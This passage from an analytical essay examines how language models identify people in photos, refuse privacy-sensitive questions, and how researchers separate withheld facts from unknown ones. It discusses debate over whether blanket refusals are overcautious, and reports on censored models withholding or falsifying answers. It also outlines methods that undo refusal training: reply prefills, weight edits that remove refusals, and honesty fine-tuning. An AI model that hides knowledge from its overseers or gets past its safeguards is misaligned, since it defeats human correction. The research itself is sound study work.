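The edited photographs show how strong this last effect is. Bao and colleagues replaced the public figure's face and asked 36 models who was in the picture. Six models still gave the original person's name at least half the time, and the highest rate was 72.7%. In one example, a model identified the person in the full edited photograph as John F. Kennedy, although it recognised that the replacement face, shown alone, wasn't his, so the name must have come from the scene.

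GPT-5.6 also named the missing person in 23.5% of its answers when asked only whether the picture was real. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 74.2%. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.6 to treat a name inferred from the scene differently from one inferred from a face. Or its training may cover direct questions about identity better than other tasks in which a name can come up.

Woolf's results are harder to interpret because the four models that named Obama may have recognised the photograph or the setting as well as his face. Mistral's misidentification of Chan as Sheryl Sandberg suggests that it also relied on more than the face, since Sandberg, a former Meta executive, often appeared in photographs with Zuckerberg but does not look like Chan.

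The film poster separates the two sources somewhat better, because it came out in April 2025, after Gemini 2.5 Flash's training data ended. Llama and Mistral recognised the film series but listed actors mainly from earlier films, so they were relying on the title or costumes. Gemini named all four actors in the right order. It could have learned the cast from earlier announcements, but it could not have learned from a cast list where each actor stood on the poster. Its answer is fairly good evidence that it used their faces.

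A test needs new photographs, cropped to the face and without text, to rule out the scene as a source of the answer. It should also include lookalikes, since an ordinary stranger may be too easy to tell from a celebrity.

### Should there be an exception for famous faces?

Refusing to name anyone in a photograph may seem excessive when the person is a president. In *Person identification evaluations*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one user objected that the restriction covered prominent people, even dead ones. Another asked who would decide which people were prominent enough, and argued that excluding everyone was simplest.

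A stronger argument for a blanket rule is that exempting famous people would require the system to try to identify everyone whose picture a user uploaded, including strangers photographed in the street. When a user types a name, the model can check whether it belongs to a public figure before giving out any facts. With a photograph, the model has to work out who the person might be before it can decide whether the exemption applies.

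This argument is sound, but it doesn't mean that the system must be able to name everyone. It could compare each face only with those of famous people and treat all others as unknown, much as Gemini reported nobody notable in Woolf's picture. It would still have to analyse every face, and it would sometimes make mistakes. It might give a private person the name of a disgraced politician they resemble. It might also recognise a crime victim from news reports, although the victim never chose a public role. With a blanket rule, developers don't have to decide such cases, and they can test the system more easily because every name it gives from a face counts as a failure.

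Blind people bear much of the burden when a model won't name people in photographs. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with impaired vision, tested a GPT-4V assistant that described photographs. By September 2023, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. Many wanted to know what the people they met or came across on social media looked like, as a sighted person would. OpenAI planned to let the assistant describe faces without naming anyone, and hoped eventually to find a way for blind users to identify people.

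An exception for public figures would help blind users with news photographs and celebrities' posts, but not with recognising a colleague across a room. A tool that recognises only people who have agreed to it might be more useful for that, and it would not depend on what a model had memorised about famous people. OpenAI left open whether blind users should receive special consideration and whether models should name public figures such as the mathematician Alan Turing.

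The rule can also hinder researchers. *ThumbnailTruth* (2025) tested whether four models could detect misleading YouTube thumbnails, and it attributed some errors to the models' failure to recognise celebrities. *Separating Clicks from Baits* (2026) gives the same accuracy figures and lists the same weakness. Neither paper establishes how many of these failures were refusals caused by the rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate model, at 93.8%, because it could often work out what a video was about without naming anyone. GPT-4o was the least accurate, at 78.6%. A model could therefore do well on this task without naming faces, but a researcher indexing an archive of unlabelled press photographs needs the names.

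## How to tell a missing fact from a refused one

A model can refuse a question whether or not it has memorised the answer, so a refusal rate alone doesn't show which facts are missing. Researchers can test for memorised facts separately by querying an earlier version of the model, asking a slightly different question, examining the mistakes the model makes when told to answer, or weakening the effect of its refusal training. Each of these tests can misclassify a refused fact as missing or a missing fact as refused.

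### Comparing a base model with its chat version

The most direct test is to ask a base model and the chat model built from it the same questions. Suppose the base model correctly answers 80 of 100 factual questions about politicians, and the chat model refuses 40, including 30 that the base model answered correctly.

| | Base model recalled the fact | Base model did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
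| Chat model refused | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Chat model answered | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The chat model withholds 30 of the 80 known facts (37.5%) and declines 10 of the 20 questions about unknown facts (50%). A researcher would test the override account by comparing the share of known facts withheld for famous people with the share withheld for obscure people, using only facts that the same rule covers.

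The calculation assumes that post-training hasn't changed what the model can recall. Ordinary safety training seems to suppress facts rather than erase them, but a developer may also have used unlearning. The order of training can matter too. Son and colleagues trained models to decline both unsafe requests and questions beyond their knowledge, and the models gave substantially fewer correct answers to factual questions when the safety training came first. Some of the 30 refusals in the example could therefore concern facts that the base model could recall but the chat model can't.

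### Why recall is only a lower bound

A correct answer shows that a model has stored a fact, unless the answer was a lucky guess. A model can also have stored a fact and still answer wrongly or not at all, so the base model in the example may have stored some of the 20 facts it failed to recall.

Suppose the model has stored ten of these 20 facts. If the chat model refused to give those ten, it withholds 40 of 90 known facts, or 44%. If it tried to give them, it withholds 30 of 90, or 33%. These are the extremes, so the share of known facts withheld lies between 33% and 44% however many of the 20 the model has stored. The share of unknown facts declined, however, could be anything from 0% to 100%. The comparison therefore measures withholding fairly well even when it misses some stored facts, but it is a poor measure of how the model handles facts it doesn't know.

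*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tests how often models answer wrongly because they failed to recall the fact. The researchers gave 16 open chat models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue, which they compare to helping someone remember a word by giving its first sound. On English questions with answers of at least two tokens, this cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random token lowered accuracy in every model.

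Recovering an answer with a cue doesn't prove that the model had stored it, because the cue itself contains information about the answer. A model that has stored only that a poet was Italian might still complete "Flor" as "Florence". Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that suited the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned equal probability. The models continued the correct ones more confidently. If they reasoned first, they could also answer most of the questions that the cue had corrected without being given the cue. So many of the errors, though not necessarily all, were probably failures of recall.

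A cue could also get past a refusal. Qi and colleagues found that refusals depend heavily on a reply's opening words, and a reply that already starts with part of a date can't start with "I'm sorry". But when Sok and colleagues started Llama 3.1's replies with a generic phrase containing no information about the answer, accuracy stayed the same. If refusals had caused many of the errors, the phrase should have corrected some of them, so this result suggests that the cues weren't getting past refusals. The same comparison would be useful for sensitive facts about people, where refusals are more likely.

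Asking again and again doesn't guarantee that a stored fact will appear either, as Gekhman and colleagues found.

### Tom Cruise's mother and her son

Recall also depends on which way round the question is asked. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" may be unable to answer a question about B whose answer is A. They asked GPT-4 for the mothers and fathers of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film site IMDb, and it named the right parent 79% of the time. They then took the resulting 1,573 pairs of parent and child and asked GPT-4 to name a child of each parent. It named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but it couldn't name Cruise as her son.

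The two percentages have different bases. GPT-4 had already named the parent in all 1,573 pairs, so it had stored all of these relationships but could state only a third of them in reverse. Even that third depends on a generous rule that counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. Berglund and colleagues allowed this because GPT-4 might name a sibling of the celebrity instead. They also report 28%, which is probably the average over all attempts.

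Privacy training might explain the gap. The question about Cruise's mother names a celebrity, whereas the reverse question names a private person and asks about her family. A model that had learned an exception for public figures might answer only the first. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, and that GPT-4 may apply this training too broadly. Such refusals would be hard to spot because the researchers told GPT-4 to reply "I don't know" if the answer was unknown or not applicable, and it might have used the same words to avoid discussing a private person.

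"The Reversal Curse" repeated its test on celebrities and their parents with base models from the Llama 1 family, to check whether privacy training explained the results. All of these models were also much better at naming the parent than the child, so the gap can arise without any privacy rule.

An experiment with invented people supports this. The researchers trained a GPT-3 base model on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model was right 96.7% of the time when given a description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. GPT-3 could reverse nearly all such statements when they appeared in the prompt, so it was capable of the reasoning involved.

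These checks don't show how much of GPT-4's gap is due to the direction of the question. The Llama models may have memorised less about celebrities, and the researchers scored them by the probability they gave to the right name rather than by counting answers. Counting GPT-4's refusals would require its base version, which OpenAI has not published. Any comparison of a base model with a chat model should at least ask both questions in the same direction, because otherwise a failure of recall could look like an effect of safety training.

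### Base models refuse too

Base models also refuse some requests, so their answers may not show what a model would say without any training to refuse. Given 100 harmful requests in the form of a conversation, the base versions of three open models (Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2 and LLaMA 1) refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions.

A base model may refuse a harmful request because refusing is a plausible thing for an assistant to do. Since late 2022, the web has also contained many of ChatGPT's refusals, which a model can learn to copy. Some developers also filter their pre-training data for safety or add examples of following instructions, which could lead to refusals too. Copying ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1's training data predate ChatGPT and its base version still refused about half of the harmful requests. It often claimed that it didn't understand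 or couldn't help, so even a base model's refusal of a harmful request can look like a lack of knowledge.

A base model can refuse much more often when the prompt casts it as an assistant. A Pythia base model refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain dialogue, but all of them when the dialogue began by describing a helpful and polite assistant. To test whether a base model knows a fact about a person, it is therefore safer to have it complete an ordinary sentence, such as the opening of a biography, than to have it play an assistant.

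If the base model refuses to give a fact it has stored, the researcher will count that fact as unknown. In the 100-fact example, the base model might have refused ten questions whose answers it had memorised. The chat model might then refuse the same ten, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it didn't know the answers.

This problem may get worse if developers start adding safety material to pre-training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes base models whose pre-training includes regular reflection on safety. Attacks meant to obtain harmful text succeeded 9.89% of the time against an ordinary base model, but 2.92% and 1.01% against two versions trained in this way. The right comparison would then be with a copy pre-trained without the safety material, which outside researchers are unlikely to have.

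### Changing one part of the question

Researchers who have only the chat model can change one part of a question and see whether the refusal disappears. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, used this approach to separate political censorship from caution about harm. They compiled 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half from tweets that the platform X had removed or withheld, and half from a collection of prompts sensitive in China, which they adapted to other countries. They had GPT-4o extract the topics of each prompt, then asked seven models whether they could answer questions about those topics.

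The table shows the percentage of usable replies that were complete refusals. The last column is

relative fall = 1 − (refusal rate for the topic question / refusal rate for the original prompt).

| Model | Original prompt (%) | Topic question (%) | Relative fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5 | 0.9 | 97 |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0 | 2.2 | 90 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7 | 4.8 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 37.4 | 7.0 | 81 |
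| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5 | 7.0 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1 | 26.7 | 58 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled into Llama 70B | 25.8 | 11.8 | 54 |

Yadav and colleagues interpret these figures in two conflicting ways. In their introduction, they treat a fall in refusals as a sign of censorship, because removing the political content made the refusals disappear. In their method, they count the remaining refusals as censorship, because a question about a topic contains nothing harmful. Llama 3.3 70B had both the largest relative fall and the fewest remaining refusals, so it censors the most on the first interpretation and the least on the second.

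Both interpretations are doubtful, because rewriting the question removes more than its political content. The new question is much milder, and a model can answer yes without giving any facts. A model might correctly answer that it can take questions about a protest movement and still refuse the original request. The 26.7% refusal rate for Llama 3.1 8B is especially unreliable. It excludes irrelevant or nonsensical replies, which made up about 87% of the model's replies to the topic questions, so it is based on only about an eighth of them.

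The researchers also left the prompt unchanged and erased the representation of politics from the model's activations. This lowered Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 63.1% to 14.9% and OLMo 7B's from 21.0% to 9.4%. Because the prompt stayed the same, this is better evidence that its political content had triggered many of Llama's refusals. But the erasure can also damage a model. LlamaGuard 3, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, could no longer do so afterwards.

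A researcher could vary a question about a public figure by changing only the fact it asks for, such as the year a senator was first elected or the year she divorced. If the model gives the year of the election but refuses to give the year of the divorce, the sensitivity of the divorce is a likely reason, provided that the base model recalls both years equally well. Changing only the name, as Reuter and Schulze did, makes the results harder to interpret for factual questions, because a different name can change both how well the model remembers the answer and whether a rule protects the person.

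### Setting memory against a text

Another option is to keep the name and change what the user says about the person. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three commercial models short texts about someone who shared a celebrity's name, and asked for that person's occupation, age bracket and country. The models could use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise had to reply that they could not determine the answer. The 995 celebrities were among the people with the most-viewed English Wikipedia pages over a year. Each text also appeared with other names, including an invented one.

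The researchers tested the models' knowledge of the celebrities with separate questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna recognised 93–99% of them and gave the right occupation for 91–93% of those they recognised.

When a text contradicted the facts about the celebrity, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, no model gave the remembered fact. The models differed when the text contained nothing relevant. Claude and Gemini always replied that they could not determine the occupation, age or country. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation in 17.0% of cases, age bracket in 14.9% and country in 6.8%, but never gave these answers for the invented names. For example, it concluded that Sheryl Crow worked in entertainment from a text saying only that she likes long walks and has a small vegetable garden. Of 359 such unsupported answers, 354 were true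 of the celebrity.

A reply of "cannot determine" is therefore no evidence that a model lacks a fact. Claude knew the occupations of most of these celebrities but withheld them all because the user told it to. An instruction can thus stop a model from stating even a well-memorised fact. This result doesn't establish whether a privacy rule learned in training has the same effect, because occupations aren't private and the instruction came from the user.

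Testing only with texts that contradicted memory would have been misleading, because GPT-5.6 Luna used its memory only when the text left a gap. Small changes in the instructions also had large effects. Offering a bonus for specific answers raised the share of remembered occupations from 17.0% to 29.3%, and warning that inaccurate annotators would be removed raised it to 25.7%. A reminder that the person might only share a celebrity's name lowered it to zero. The model's weights stayed the same, so the instructions must have caused these differences.

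Wang and Song found mixed evidence on whether fame made remembered facts harder to suppress. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the remembered occupation in 30.7% of cases for people who had attracted steady attention during the year, but in 7.3% for those whose attention came in a single month. People who attract steady attention may also appear in more training text and be remembered better. Yet the total number of page views made no clear difference. Even the least viewed third of these people are very famous, so the study can't show how the model would treat minor public figures.

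### Do refusals follow errors?

If a model declines because it lacks facts, it should decline most often when it would otherwise be wrong. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, turned this idea into a score. They are a different team from the Pan and Xu who studied political censorship in Chinese models. Their score, the Refusal Index, is a rank correlation:

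Refusal Index = correlation between rank(rᵢ) and rank(wᵢ).

Here rᵢ is the probability that the model declines question i, and wᵢ is the probability that it gets the question wrong. The index is 1 if, of any two questions, the model is more likely to decline the one it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

One reply to each question doesn't reveal these probabilities, so the researchers estimate the index from two rounds. In the first round, the model may decline. In the second, they tell it to answer the questions it declined. This sorts the questions into four groups, according to whether the model declined and whether its answer was wrong. The researchers then assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the tendency to decline it and one for the tendency to get it wrong, and that both follow a bell curve. They find the correlation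 ρ between the scores that makes the four observed counts most likely, and convert it with

Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

Suppose the chat model in the 100-fact example now answers all 40 questions it declined, and gets only the 30 it knows right. Suppose also that the first time, it wrongly answered the ten questions it attempted without knowing the answer. Its error rate is then 25% on the questions it declined and 17% on those it first answered. This gives a ρ of about 0.18 and an index of about 0.17, so refusals and errors are only weakly correlated. Policy refusals would produce this kind of result, because they depend on the type of fact and not on whether the model knows it.

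The index stays fairly stable when a model becomes more cautious. Pan and colleagues used four sets of instructions to make five models decline more or less often. The refusal rate varied by 39% of its average, and the index by only 9% of its own. Across 16 models, model family predicted the index better than size or accuracy did. Claude models scored highest, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models scored lower than their accuracy would suggest.

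Five open models scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on the index for questions based on Wikipedia. Their refusals matched their errors only loosely even though the questions were harmless, so a low index doesn't prove that a privacy rule is at work. The model may just be bad at detecting which facts it has memorised. Comparing the same model's index on harmless and sensitive facts would be more informative. If the index was much lower for the sensitive facts, a rule would be the likely reason.

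A high index can also mislead. Models have seldom memorised private phone numbers, so a rule against giving them out mostly causes refusals of questions that the model would get wrong anyway. A more serious problem arises in the second round, when researchers tell the model to answer. A policy refusal may persist, and Pan and colleagues count refusals as errors. If the model in the example kept refusing all 40 questions, the index would rise from 0.17 to 1, and a model that was withholding 30 known facts would appear perfectly aware of what it doesn't know. This matters little for the trivia that Pan and colleagues used, but it could invalidate a study of private facts.

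### Drawing out withheld facts

The best evidence that a model was withholding a fact is that it states the fact once researchers weaken the training that suppressed it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this on two Qwen3 models. When asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, these models often refuse or give false answers, but they occasionally answer truthfully.

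The researchers used 90 questions on 12 subjects that are sensitive in China, with more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might include. They took the facts from answers by GPT-4.1 mini, a model without this censorship, keeping only those that appeared in at least three of its 20 answers to a question and that another model confirmed. They then collected ten answers to each question from the censored models and counted a fact as revealed if more of the ten answers stated it than contradicted it.

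Comparing correct statements with contradictions helps to guard against lucky guesses, which become more likely the more often one asks. If a model picks a birthday at random each time, the chance that it names the right one at least once in n attempts is

1 − (364/365)ⁿ.

A model that guesses a person's birthday at random has a 2.7% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, but a 94% chance in 1,000. If a study counted one correct answer in 1,000 attempts as knowledge, the model would appear to know nearly everyone's birthday.

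Casademunt and colleagues tried several families of technique:

- instructions to be truthful
- truthful answers to unrelated questions, placed earlier in the conversation
- continuing a text outside the usual chat format
- further training on honesty in general
- changes to the model's activations, or to its weights so as to remove refusals

Putting examples before the question, prompting outside the chat format and training for honesty drew out withheld facts most reliably. The smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, gave 26% of the facts in its ordinary answers and 73% after honesty training. The training material had nothing to do with the censored subjects, so it can't have taught the model these facts. The model must already have stored about 73% of them, and its ordinary answers left out almost two thirds of those.

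Pan and Xu left open whether Chinese models lack politically sensitive facts or withhold them. The smaller Qwen3 model had most of these facts and withheld many of them. However, Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that drew a mixture of true and false answers over ones that the models always refused, which favoured subjects the models had some knowledge of. The 73% therefore doesn't apply to sensitive subjects in general, and the study can't show how often censored models refuse.

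Some of these methods may have worked for reasons other than honesty. Training on ordinary chat data also made the answers more truthful, as did filling the conversation with unrelated exchanges. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that such methods interfere with the model's ability to hide information. This would fit other evidence that later training can undo suppression even when that training has nothing to do with the suppressed facts.

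The researchers also tried prompting three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, with earlier examples and with text outside the chat format. The models' ordinary answers had scored below 30 out of 100 for accuracy and completeness, and both methods improved them considerably, but no technique removed all false answers. These methods can show that a model knows a fact, but if the fact stays missing after every attempt, the model may either lack it or still be withholding it.

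### Reading knowledge without getting the answer

A model's judgements of its own answers can also show that it has memorised a fact. If it makes a false claim and then labels that claim false, it probably had the relevant knowledge. Casademunt and colleagues showed the censored models their own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. The models judged accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini. The wording of the question affects the result, though. When the researchers asked the smaller model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate, it answered yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

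Probes provide a check that takes less compute. The researchers told the model to make simple statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and to be either accurate or inaccurate, then trained some probes on those statements. These probes detected false answers about as well as the model's own judgements did in the smaller Qwen3 model, but less well in Qwen3-32B.

Probes for falsehood assess a model's answer, so they are little use when it refuses to give one. A probe for refusal doesn't solve this problem, because it detects a refusal much more easily than the reason for it. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, Son and colleagues found that probes for the signal common to knowledge and safety refusals beat a control with shuffled labels by about 0.45, while probes for the difference between the two kinds of refusal beat it by only about 0.11.

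When a model refuses a question, probing for the fact itself with Gekhman and colleagues' method is more useful. If the probe picks out the correct answers far more often than chance, the model has probably stored the facts it refuses to give. The probe's training examples must not include the people in the test, or the probe might learn the answers from those examples instead of from the model.
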